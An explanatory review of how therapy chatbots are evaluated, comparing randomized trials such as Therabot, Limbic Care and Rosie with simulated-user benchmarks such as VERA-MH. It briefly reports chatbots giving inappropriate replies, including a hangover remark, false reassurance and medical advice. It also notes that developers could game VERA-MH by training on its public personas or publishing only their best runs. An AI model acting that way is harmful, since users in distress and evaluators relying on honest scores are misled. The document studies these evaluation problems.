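# What randomized trials of therapy chatbots teach about validating deployed AI behavior

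## Therapy chatbots, trials, benchmarks and safety claims

A therapy chatbot is a program that converses in writing with people about their mental health, usually to ease depression or anxiety. Most teach techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which people learn to notice negative thoughts, examine them and replace them with more accurate ones. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, trace the idea to ELIZA, a scripted program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that mirrored users' statements back to them in the 1960s. Controlled testing came half a century later, when Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, compared college students who used a bot named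 Woebot for two weeks with students who received only information. Depression fell significantly in the Woebot group.

Woebot was a rule-based chatbot, meaning it chose among replies people had written in advance. In a generative chatbot, a large language model composes the replies. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced the first clinical trial of a generative therapy bot, Therabot. The Woebot app closed the same year, which *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links to the wider move toward generative systems.

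*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that one in eight American adolescents and young adults uses an AI chatbot for some form of mental health support. Many people skip specialist products altogether, so we need to know what evidence would show that general assistants are safe, as well as small clinical apps. Therapy chatbots are a good place to study this question because researchers have tested them both on real people and in simulated conversations.

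### How each kind of bot produces a reply

Woebot Health (2024) explains how its chatbot, Woebot, works using the example of a user who types "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me." A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, compares the message with a list of problems such as relationships, sleep, money worries and symptoms of anxiety or depression. Two categories fit, so the bot sends a stock line asking whether the user is dealing with stress or anxiety and also with a relationship problem. If the user says yes, the bot follows one branch of a decision tree, for instance to an exercise for challenging the thought that the coworkers dislike them. Other classifiers detect the user's mood, or whether the user has ignored the question. One looks for language that suggests danger, and if it finds some, the bot offers a list of crisis lines.

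Woebot Health's writers drafted every line its chatbot used, and its clinicians reviewed each one. A scripted bot like this fails mainly by taking the wrong branch, so it gives a sound reply at the wrong moment.

When a user sends the same message to Therabot, the software combines the bot's standing instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far and the new message, and passes the text to a language model. The model calculates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The reply might be a question about what happened at work, a suggested exercise, or an assurance that the coworkers surely like the user, which is comforting but possibly false. The same message could produce a different reply the next day. A clinician can in principle read a rule-based bot's entire script before release, but a generative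 bot has no script, so the clinician can only read samples of what the model tends to produce.

Developers can put guardrails around the model. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, built a generative version of Woebot that would have put the coworker message through several checks. One classifier looked for signs that users meant to harm themselves or others and kept flagged messages from reaching the language model. Another blocked gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the bot's instructions. The prompt forbade diagnosis and medical advice, and software checked the model's replies for banned words and faulty formatting. Even so, when one user wrote only that they felt hungover, the bot replied, without breaking any of these rules, that drinking too much "can mean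 having a good time and creating memories."

Many products mix the two designs, and published labels are unreliable. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* notes that one review classed Woebot as retrieval-based, meaning it picks from stored replies, while another called it AI-driven. A pooled result for "AI chatbots" may therefore come largely from trials of scripted ones.

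### What a randomized trial measures

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison. With enough participants, the groups will be roughly similar in severity, motivation and other traits, including those nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the product. In a trial by Campellone and colleagues, 160 adults received either the generative or the rule-based version of Woebot, depending on a random digit in their access code.

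The control group matters because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without it. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that, in the Therabot trial, people with the bot improved by 6.1 points on a standard depression questionnaire over four weeks, while people on a waitlist without the bot improved by 2.6. Without the waitlist group, a reader would have credited Therabot with all 6.1 points. An active control, such as a self-help book or a different app, is a harder test than a waitlist because it also gives people something to do and some reason to expect improvement.

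Trials use blinding, which means keeping people ignorant of the group they are in, because expectations can affect results. Researchers can't blind people to being on a waitlist, because they notice that they have received nothing. Campellone and colleagues compared two versions of one app, so they could blind both the participants and the statistician. The blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66% guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rule-based group, and Woebot Health reported that most people in both groups believed they had the generative bot.

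A study that measures ten outcomes may well find one favorable result by luck. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to present that result as their original goal, because they have already published their plan. The Woebot comparison went onto a public registry in July 2023, before recruitment began in October. Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see that they did. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) registered their review of chatbot studies, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, later added rule-based bots to it, and reported the change.

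Researchers usually report a trial's result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores. If the chatbot group improves by three points more than the control group on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of six points, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers calculate a 95% interval with a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

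Du and colleagues' review shows why the interval deserves as much attention as the effect size. For depression, they found a pooled effect of 0.27 for rule-based bots, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The effect for generative bots was larger, at 0.41, but the evidence for it was weaker because the interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, from a substantial worsening to an implausibly large benefit.

### What a benchmark measures

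A benchmark requires inputs, written criteria and a grader, but no patients. In the simplest version, a tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts, and a person or another language model marks each reply against the criteria. The result is typically the share of replies that were acceptable, which describes the model's text rather than anyone's health.

VERA-MH, which Belli and colleagues developed at the mental health company Spring Health, is a more elaborate example that tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. The developers created 100 personas who differ in age, money troubles, isolation and history. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test. A second language model then grades the chatbot using a flowchart of up to 35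 questions, most of them yes-or-no, with the most serious failings first. It judges whether the chatbot noticed the signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive and was open about the limits of AI. Evaluating one company's model this way costs about $220, so a developer can afford to repeat it before every release.

The model that grades conversations and the model that simulates users both need to be checked against human judgment. The grader agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, which was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated users are less reliable. Clinicians who read the conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) usually recognized the intended level of suicide risk, but their ratings of disclosure, meaning how openly the user reveals the risk, exactly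 matched the intended level in only a minority of cases. Most mismatches were off by a single category, but they still matter because a user who only hints at suicidal thoughts is a harder test than one who states them.

Belli and colleagues built VERA-MH to measure safety and left benefit aside. A chatbot could do well on it without making anybody less depressed.

### From a risky situation to harm

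Trials and benchmarks measure different quantities, and an idea from the safety engineering of medical devices helps to relate them. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe, as Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, explain. Engineers who apply the standard often split the probability in two: the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and the chance that it leads to harm. With a chatbot the reply comes in between, which gives three terms:

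*chance of harm = chance that a risky situation arises × chance of a bad reply in that situation × chance that the bad reply leads to harm*

In symbols, this is P(H) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(H | S, B), where S is the situation, B is the bad reply, H is the harm and the vertical bar means "given."

Figures for ChatGPT show how many people a chatbot's failures could affect, although they describe GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent as 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people. That implies about 800 million weekly users, of whom about 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis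 or mania. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5 met the company's own standards 92% of the time. If GPT-5 failed at the same 8% rate with those 560,000 people, about 45,000 of them would get a reply that fell short of those standards.

The number of people harmed depends heavily on the last term. If one bad reply in a thousand led to harm, 45 people would be harmed each week; at one in a hundred thousand, fewer than one would. This term is also the hardest to measure, because researchers seldom learn what a person did after a bad reply and cannot ethically send bad replies on purpose. The other two inputs are rough too. OpenAI tested on hard cases, so 8% is probably too high for ordinary traffic, and it acknowledges that such rare conversations are difficult to detect.

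Benchmarks estimate the middle term. Monitoring after release mainly helps estimate the first, but a company can also check the middle term by grading real conversations. OpenAI did this when it estimated that an update had reduced noncompliant replies in live traffic by 65%. The first term depends at least as much on who the users are as on the model. In the Woebot comparison, the classifier flagged concerning language from about a quarter of the generative group within two weeks, even though the study had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or a recent attempt.

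A randomized trial compares how people fare with and without the bot, so it does not separate the terms. Its result also includes harm that the bot prevents and harm that does not come from a reply, as when someone puts off seeing a doctor because the app feels like enough.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the middle term, the probability that software fails, and suggests setting it to 1. For a chatbot, that would mean assuming a bad reply in every risky situation. A developer who can run hundreds of test conversations should be able to make a better estimate, provided the test situations resemble the real ones. But there is little official guidance on how to do this. BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* covers machine learning but expressly excludes large language models and generative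 AI.

The formula also assumes that harm comes from an identifiable bad reply, which is not always true. Belli and colleagues point out that a response that is safe on its own can become harmful when a chatbot gives it repeatedly. For example, a person who worries about their coworkers might get a warm, sensible answer every evening and, over months, gradually stop raising the matter with friends. Every reply would pass a grader, so the middle term and the product would both be zero, yet the person would end up lonelier. VERA-MH would miss this because it scores each conversation independently. A trial that ran long enough and measured loneliness could detect it.

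Multiplying numbers from different sources creates a less obvious problem. The formula requires the rate of bad replies in situations that real users bring, but a benchmark measures the rate in situations its designers imagined. The terms can also change together. For example, a bot that asks directly about suicidal thoughts will prompt more users to disclose them, which raises the measured first term while quite possibly reducing the harm.

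### Four kinds of safety claim

People who call a chatbot safe may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The most modest claim is that the model replies acceptably to a list of cases. Benchmarks and transcript reviews can both support this claim directly. Before their trial, Campellone and colleagues had testers pose as 42 personas and found no guardrail violations. After the trial, they reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and again found none. These are good results for the replies, but they don't show how the users fared.

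A developer might instead claim that users end up no worse than they would have been without the chatbot. Testing this claim requires a comparison group, and the lower end of the confidence interval matters more than the point estimate. Du and colleagues' pooled result for rule-based bots can support the claim for depression, at least for the average user, but their result for generative bots cannot, because its interval extends down to −0.73. Even if the average user did no worse, a minority may have, and the published studies give little help in identifying them. Im and Woo's table shows no safety result for 13 of its 14 chatbot studies.

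Claims about rates are harder to support. To show, for example, that fewer than one user in 10,000 attempts suicide in a given month, researchers need an agreed definition of a suicide attempt, a reliable way to find cases and a very large number of users. Observing that a few hundred people stay well for a few weeks can't show that the rate is that low.

Finally, a chatbot may be safe only with human supervision. Therabot's staff checked its replies after it had sent them. National Elf Service counts 15 times that staff stepped in over safety concerns and 13 times that they corrected an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested the bot and its staff together, so a company that released the same bot without the staff could not rely on the result. Woebot Health states that nobody there reviews concerning language in real time. VERA-MH cannot test claims about supervision because it scores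 only the chatbot's text and excludes any handover to a human outside the conversation.

All four claims need to state the conditions under which they hold. IMDRF offers manufacturers a model statement of intended use, with blanks for the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting and the people who should not use the product. For the Woebot comparison, the completed statement would describe two weeks of use by English-speaking American adults who had smartphones and reported no suicidal plan or intent and no suicide attempt in the past year. That trial largely excluded the kinds of high-risk users that VERA-MH simulates.

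## The case for randomized trials with real users

A company could read every conversation its chatbot has ever had, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether its users are better or worse off. The transcripts don't show how the same people would have fared without the bot. Supporters of trials start from this problem, which only a comparison group can solve.

The other argument for randomized trials is that preregistration makes it harder for researchers to hide a disappointing result. People who build a therapy bot generally expect it to work. Three trials published in 2026 failed to confirm what their teams had hoped to show, and they arguably do more for the method's reputation than the successful trials do.

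Randomized trials of therapy chatbots began with the Woebot trial of 2017. It had 70 participants, with an average age of 22, according to *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026). A trial of that size gives only a rough estimate of the benefit, and its two-week length was too short to show whether a benefit lasts. But it showed that researchers could test a chatbot much as they test a course of psychotherapy. Eight years later, Dartmouth described the Therabot trial as the first of a generative therapy bot, although Sohn and colleagues classify the bots in several earlier trials as generative.

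### Therabot against a waitlist

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth recruited 210 adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. Every participant had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these. According to National Elf Service, 142 had depression, 116 had anxiety and 89 were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use the bot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The researchers measured symptoms at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks, and only seven people dropped out.

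They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 27. Average scores fell as follows.

| | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waitlist | Difference | Waitlist fall as a share of Therabot fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 | 43% |
| Week 8 | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 | 53% |

At week four, Therabot users had improved by 3.5 points more than the waitlist group, and this difference is the best estimate of what Therabot contributed. The other 2.63 points, or 43% of the users' improvement, would probably have happened anyway. By week eight the waitlist group had improved further, and that share had risen to more than half.

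The 3.5-point estimate is uncertain. If the 142 people with depression were split about evenly between the groups, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points. So the bot very likely helped, but the benefit could be modest or large.

Dartmouth publicized the trial with a different number, an average 51% reduction in symptoms among people with depression. *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), also from Dartmouth, repeated the figure more than a year later. A caption in the original announcement ties the result to week eight, so the 51% corresponds to the fall of 7.93 points, which would put the average starting score at about 15.5. A waitlist group with the same starting score would have improved by about 27% without the bot, leaving about 24 percentage points attributable to Therabot. The 51% accurately describes the change in users'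 symptoms, but a reader who takes it as the bot's effect will overestimate that effect by a factor of two. The announcement mentions the control group but gives no figure for how much its depression eased.

Results for the other conditions were similar. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks (interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight weeks. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight weeks, but the lower end of the eight-week interval was 0.07, which would be a negligible benefit.

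According to the research summary site C4TBH, 95% of people with access to Therabot tried it, and on average they sent 260 messages, were active on 24 days and spent a little over six hours with it. The most persistent user was active on 60 days, so at least some of these totals must include the period after the prompts stopped. On seven-point scales, users rated Therabot 5.3 for satisfaction and 4.9 for resembling a real therapist.

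The team also measured therapeutic alliance, the trust and sense of shared work between a patient and a therapist. The average score was 3.59, which they found similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. Jacobson also compared the improvement in symptoms with what people get from good outpatient cognitive therapy. Neither comparison was randomized, because the trial had no group that saw a therapist. Both compared Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been sicker or less comfortable with technology. C4TBH lists an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy among the next steps for research.

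The staff who checked Therabot's replies contacted users 13 times to correct something the bot had said, such as medical advice. They also made 15 safety interventions, for reasons that included expressions of suicidal thoughts. About 100 active users sent 260 messages each, so there was roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. This low rate covers only the replies that reviewers noticed and thought worth correcting, all of which had already reached users. In terms of the risk formula, the staff could lower the chance that a bad reply would lead to harm, but not the chance of a bad reply.

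Even after a successful trial, Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health." He said a study team has to be ready to intervene at once when a user is in danger or the bot goes wrong. The team also needed to review the bot's text before they could responsibly give it to patients. Jacobson said that in evaluations of earlier versions, more than 90% of Therabot's responses were consistent with good therapeutic practice, which gave the team the confidence to proceed.

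### Workbooks, ChatGPT and group therapy as comparisons

Beating a waitlist shows that a chatbot is better than nothing, at least for a few weeks. Limbic, a London company, put its own generative app, Limbic Care, through a harder test. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with digital workbooks that taught the same CBT exercises in the same order, so the trial could isolate what the conversation added.

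The team used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores and were not in therapy. The researchers assigned 322 people to the app and 218 to a workbook for six weeks, and later excluded nine people in the workbook group who had been exposed to both. They paid participants for filling in surveys but not for using the materials, so the usage figures reflect how much people chose to use them.

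App users opened their materials 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on them. The researchers had predicted that the app would also reduce symptoms more, but anxiety and depression fell by comparable amounts in both groups. Companies can easily measure time spent in an app, but in this trial it was a poor guide to how much users benefited.

Before the trial, the team studied 240 patients in therapy with Britain's National Health Service, of whom 147 had chosen to install Limbic Care and 93 had never logged in. Anxiety improved by 0.8 points more on a 21-point scale among those who installed the app. The trial's result is more telling because the researchers then recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about that size, and they found no such advantage. The settings differed, since the British patients also had therapists and their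 comparison group had no matching workbook. But patients who choose to install an extra app are also likely to differ from those who don't, perhaps in motivation, and a randomized trial removes that difference.

Preregistration only partly constrained this trial. McFadyen and colleagues call the trial preregistered, but by their own dates they registered it on June 10, 2024, five days after they had invited participants. They had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to time spent because they couldn't track individual pages of the workbook. They also changed the statistical question. Their protocol described a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, but they instead tested whether the app was superior.

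They disclosed all of this, but the last change limits what the null result can support. A trial that finds no difference between two treatments hasn't shown that they are equal, because the true difference may be too small for it to detect. To show that the app was no worse than the workbook, the researchers would have had to show that any shortfall was smaller than a margin chosen in advance. They did add analyses that can weigh the evidence for no difference, but only after the fact. Yet in a summary on the company's website, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) call the app "as safe and effective as digital workbooks."

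Another trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared a specialist bot with a general one. The researchers asked 44 adults to hold nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a generative bot that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which people set goals and look for small steps toward them. They asked another 60 to talk as often to ordinary ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. A further 43 received no treatment. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Neither bot did significantly better than no treatment on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

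The researchers had predicted that ChatMind would outperform ChatGPT, but it did not do so significantly on any measure. The trial was a pilot, large enough to detect only a very big effect, so it doesn't show that specialist design adds nothing. The interval for the effect size of the difference between the two bots on the PHQ-9 runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so either could be moderately better. The dropout figures conflict, with 64% of the ChatMind group completing the final survey according to the text, but 66% of that group listed as dropouts in a table. Still, the trial is one of the few in which researchers randomly assigned people to a general assistant of the kind many already use for support.

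Kuta and colleagues point out that neither bot's effect reached 3.3 points, which they take as the smallest clinically meaningful change on the PHQ-9. Therabot's 3.5-point advantage over the waitlist would just exceed that threshold. Heinz and colleagues used a stricter threshold of five points. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but the difference from the waitlist was smaller. These thresholds describe change in one person, however, and an average difference of 3.5 points could arise because some people improved a great deal and others hardly at all.

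A chatbot can keep its advantage even in a tougher comparison. Anat Schoshani and colleagues randomly assigned university students in psychological distress to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, the students with the AI had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. The investigators still think such a system is probably best used alongside other care or as an early step, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

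### Rosie and the twelve-month null result

Rosie is a generative chatbot that answers health questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Its developers also hoped it would benefit mental health, and the University of Maryland's *Rosie Learns Spanish* describes plans to test whether it would lower the risk of postpartum depression and reduce emergency room visits. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports the outcome of a trial in *JAMA Network Open* that followed people for a year.

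The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half joined a book club that sent them children's books every month but no health advice. Rosie's users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, and nearly all of them asked at least one.

After 12 months, depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.23 points lower in the Rosie group than in the book club, with an interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. Anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher. The researchers also found no significant difference in emergency visits, postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep.

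These intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of much more than a point. But the participants had little room to improve. Their median depression score at the start was 3 out of 27, so about half could not have dropped by the 3.5 points that separated Therabot's users from the waitlist. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a 30-person pilot of a Spanish version in which both groups also began with low scores. Rosie's result is therefore compatible with Therabot's, and suggests that giving a health chatbot to people who are mostly well will not noticeably reduce their depression, even over a year. The investigators add that the control group's books and optional contact with staff may have narrowed the gap, and that they did not systematically measure participants' other mental health care.

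The trial also shows what can go wrong without a control group. Rosie users who engaged more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher, so a company with only usage data might have concluded that the bot was making people anxious. In Limbic's trial, users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions saw their anxiety fall more, and a company might have concluded that the app was reducing it. Yet in both trials the randomized comparison showed no significant difference in anxiety. Anxious mothers may ask more questions, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to sit through a guided session. Usage data alone can't separate these explanations from a real effect of the bot.

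### The pooled evidence

Sohn and colleagues found 39 randomized trials in a search that ran to October 2025. Across 38 of them, with 7,401 participants, chatbots reduced depression with an effect size of 0.31 (interval 0.17 to 0.46). The effect size for anxiety was 0.28 (interval 0.05 to 0.51). In Limbic's trial, PHQ-9 depression scores had a standard deviation of about five points, so an effect of 0.31 in a similar group would be about a point and a half.

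A developer can't assume that a new bot will have an effect of 0.3 just because that was the average, since the studies behind that average differ so much. One bot taught women about fertility, and another helped people with Parkinson's disease practice smiling and speech. Sohn and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the variation among the depression results, and 94% among the anxiety results, reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

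Some of the variation seems to depend on who the participants were. The effect on depression was 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms, and 0.07 in people without notable symptoms. Therabot and Rosie fit this pattern well. Sohn and colleagues warn that the larger effect in clinical groups may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme when measured again. But control groups should regress about as much as chatbot groups, as the improvement in Therabot's waitlist group illustrates, so the effect should mostly cancel out when the two are compared. A better reason for caution is that the trials in clinical groups may differ from the others in more than severity, such as in length or the kind of help the bot offered.

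The reviewers found no significant difference between rule-based and generative bots, though their review included only a few generative ones. They rated 35 of the 39 trials as having a high risk of bias. Critics of the trial literature begin their argument with ratings like this one.

### Waitlists, expectations and missing studies

One complaint is that waitlists inflate effects. People who know they will get a chatbot in a month may put off calling a doctor or trying something else. They may also be disappointed and say so on the questionnaire. The waitlist group would then do worse than people who had never heard of the study, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

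Sohn and colleagues looked for such a pattern by comparing trials that used a waitlist, or assessments alone, with trials that gave the control group information or some other activity. They found no significant difference in effects. This is weak reassurance, because results varied so much within each category that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Several individual trials fit the critics' view better. Therabot, ChatMind and ChatGPT all reduced depression more than no treatment did, while Limbic Care did no better than a workbook and Rosie did no better than a book club. But those trials also differ in length, symptom severity and type of bot, and the students in Schoshani's trial did better with the AI than with group therapy. The control group is therefore only one possible explanation.

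Trialists can reasonably reply that a waitlist comparison tests whether a chatbot is better than nothing, which is what matters for people who would otherwise get no help. Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. To make the comparison fairer, his team also planned the same amount of researcher contact for both groups where possible.

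That reply was stronger before general chatbots became common. Kuta and colleagues had to tell their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological support during the study, but nobody outside a trial gets that instruction. If a person's realistic alternative to a new therapy app is the assistant already on their phone, then a waitlist is an easier comparison than the app would face in practice. The same would apply to a new version of a general assistant, since most of its users would otherwise have the old version.

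Blinding is harder to fix. In most of these trials, people who know whether they have a chatbot rate their own symptoms, which is the main reason the trials were rated poorly in Sohn and colleagues' review. The developers of the generative Woebot avoided this problem by comparing two versions of one app, but that design can only show whether one version is better than the other, not whether either works. Sohn and colleagues recommend that clinicians rate the symptoms instead. Clinicians can do this without knowing which group a person is in, as long as the person doesn't reveal it.

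People generally expect more from a new AI app than from a static workbook, so this bias should tilt the results toward the app. That is a reason to discount a positive result such as Therabot's, but it can't easily explain a null one. Limbic's participants knew who had the AI, and the two groups still had similar results. For harm, however, the bias could help explain a null result, because people who like a chatbot may play down problems it has caused them.

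Unpublished studies may also distort the average. If researchers publish small trials mainly when the results are good, the small trials in a review will show larger effects than the big ones. Sohn and colleagues found this pattern for depression but not for anxiety. They caution that the test for it is less accurate when results vary as much as these do. If the pattern does come from missing studies, the true average effect on depression is smaller than 0.31.

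Registration is a partial remedy because anyone can look up a registered trial and ask why its results never appeared. A company that tests its chatbot in private and dislikes the score leaves no such record. But the remedy depends on researchers registering before they begin and then keeping to the plan. The dates and changes in Limbic's registration show that even a team that publishes disappointing results may follow these practices loosely.

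### Why a benefit is not proof of safety

A chatbot can help the average user and still harm some. Therabot users' scores fell by an average of 6.13 points, but the standard deviation was 6.12, so the average hides wide variation. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one user in six would have stayed the same or got worse over the four weeks. The same would be true of about one in three people on the waitlist, so these figures don't suggest that the bot made people worse.

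The average result in Rosie's trial supports the claim that users end up no worse off, because the interval rules out a rise in depression scores of more than 0.59 points. The researchers also compared how many people in each group had moderate to severe depression after a year. The ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36, so the data are compatible with Rosie having reduced moderate to severe depression by 30% or more than doubled it. The average alone doesn't show this uncertainty about the people with most at stake.

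Defenders of trials can point to another result from the same study. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group unexpectedly reported 40% more pregnancy complications than the book club, with an interval from 2% to 92% more. The difference may well be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes and it did not appear when they analyzed the data over time. They also suggest that Rosie may have made its users more aware of symptoms, and so more likely to report them. But a team that graded Rosie's answers would have had no reason to look for this difference. Even a team that did look could not have known that Rosie's users were reporting more complications than usual without the book club for comparison, because any group of pregnant women will have some.

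Evidence about benefit also affects how much risk is acceptable. Doctors tolerate serious side effects from a drug that saves lives, but very few from one that does nothing. Therabot's 3.5-point benefit could justify some risk for people with depression who have no other help, at least with staff monitoring. The case for accepting risk from Limbic's app is weaker, because a workbook improved people's symptoms as much and can't generate a harmful reply.

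The Therabot researchers do not treat their result as proof of safety. Heinz has called for rigorous benchmarks of safety, efficacy and tone for developing and testing these systems, and for close supervision by mental health experts.

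## The case for benchmarks and simulated conversations

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they can test a chatbot on simulated users who are suicidal, psychotic or 14 years old without harming anyone. Trials tend to exclude the people a bad reply could hurt most, as the Woebot comparison did. No ethics board would let researchers give suicidal people an untested chatbot to see how often it fails them.

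Simulation also makes it easy to repeat a test. If a chatbot mishandles a situation once in 200 conversations, a tester who runs that situation 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of seeing the failure. In a trial, the situation might never come up. Testers can also put many products through the same situations. The largest benchmark described below covers 18 chatbots, each with two sets of instructions. A trial of all 36 combinations, with groups the size of Therabot's, would need about 3,800 people.

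Speed matters too, because companies replace their models often. The Therabot trial followed people for eight weeks, while a developer can rerun an automated benchmark on a new version within hours, before anyone uses it.

### VERA-MH step by step

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) first described VERA-MH's pairing of simulated users with an automated grader in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. They considered simpler designs for the finished benchmark. A fixed script can't react to what the chatbot writes, so the exchange soon stops resembling a conversation. Paying people to pretend to be suicidal would be slow and expensive, and Belli and colleagues think it would also raise ethical questions.

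The developers began with only ten personas. For the current set, they assigned every trait except suicide risk at random, used language models to draft biographies and sample phrases, and had clinicians check the results. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model, because language models tend to fall back on stereotypes. As a result, VERA-MH can't show whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently.

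The early simulated users were unconvincing. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told the model playing them to match each persona's way of writing and to end the conversation when the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration, as real ones might.

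Suppose the persona is an isolated man in debt, at high risk, who only hints at his thoughts. He might write that his family would manage fine without him. The chatbot replies, and the exchange continues until he leaves or reaches the turn limit. The grading model then works through its flowchart of questions. If the chatbot missed the hint, the grader rates it "high potential for harm" on detecting risk, the first of five dimensions, then moves on to the next. The other ratings are "best practice," "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "not relevant." One serious failing results in the worst rating on that dimension, even if the rest of the conversation was good.

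The output is a grid of 20 percentages, four ratings for each of five dimensions. Developers can trace a bad rating to the question that caused it, so they know what to fix. But the grader stops at the first failing in each dimension, so it may miss others. The grid also makes it hard to tell which of two chatbots is safer.

Anyone can download the personas, so a company could train its chatbot to do well with them. The software generates new conversations for every run, which makes memorizing answers harder, but the personas stay the same. Belli and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could run the test several times and publish its best result, and VERA-MH has no registry to discourage this.

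### What agreement with clinicians establishes

For the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the researchers used the original ten personas to simulate 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They used the same scoring form as the automated grader.

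The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82) on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the grader agreed with the clinicians' majority at 0.81 (interval 0.75 to 0.87). Three other grading models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. When one model graded the same conversations five times, its ratings barely changed. A developer can therefore use the grader instead of these clinicians and get broadly the same ratings.

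However, the graders missed about one in five of the ratings that most clinicians considered high potential for harm, catching between 77% and 85% depending on the model. The clinicians also had trouble with these ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." Changing the answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

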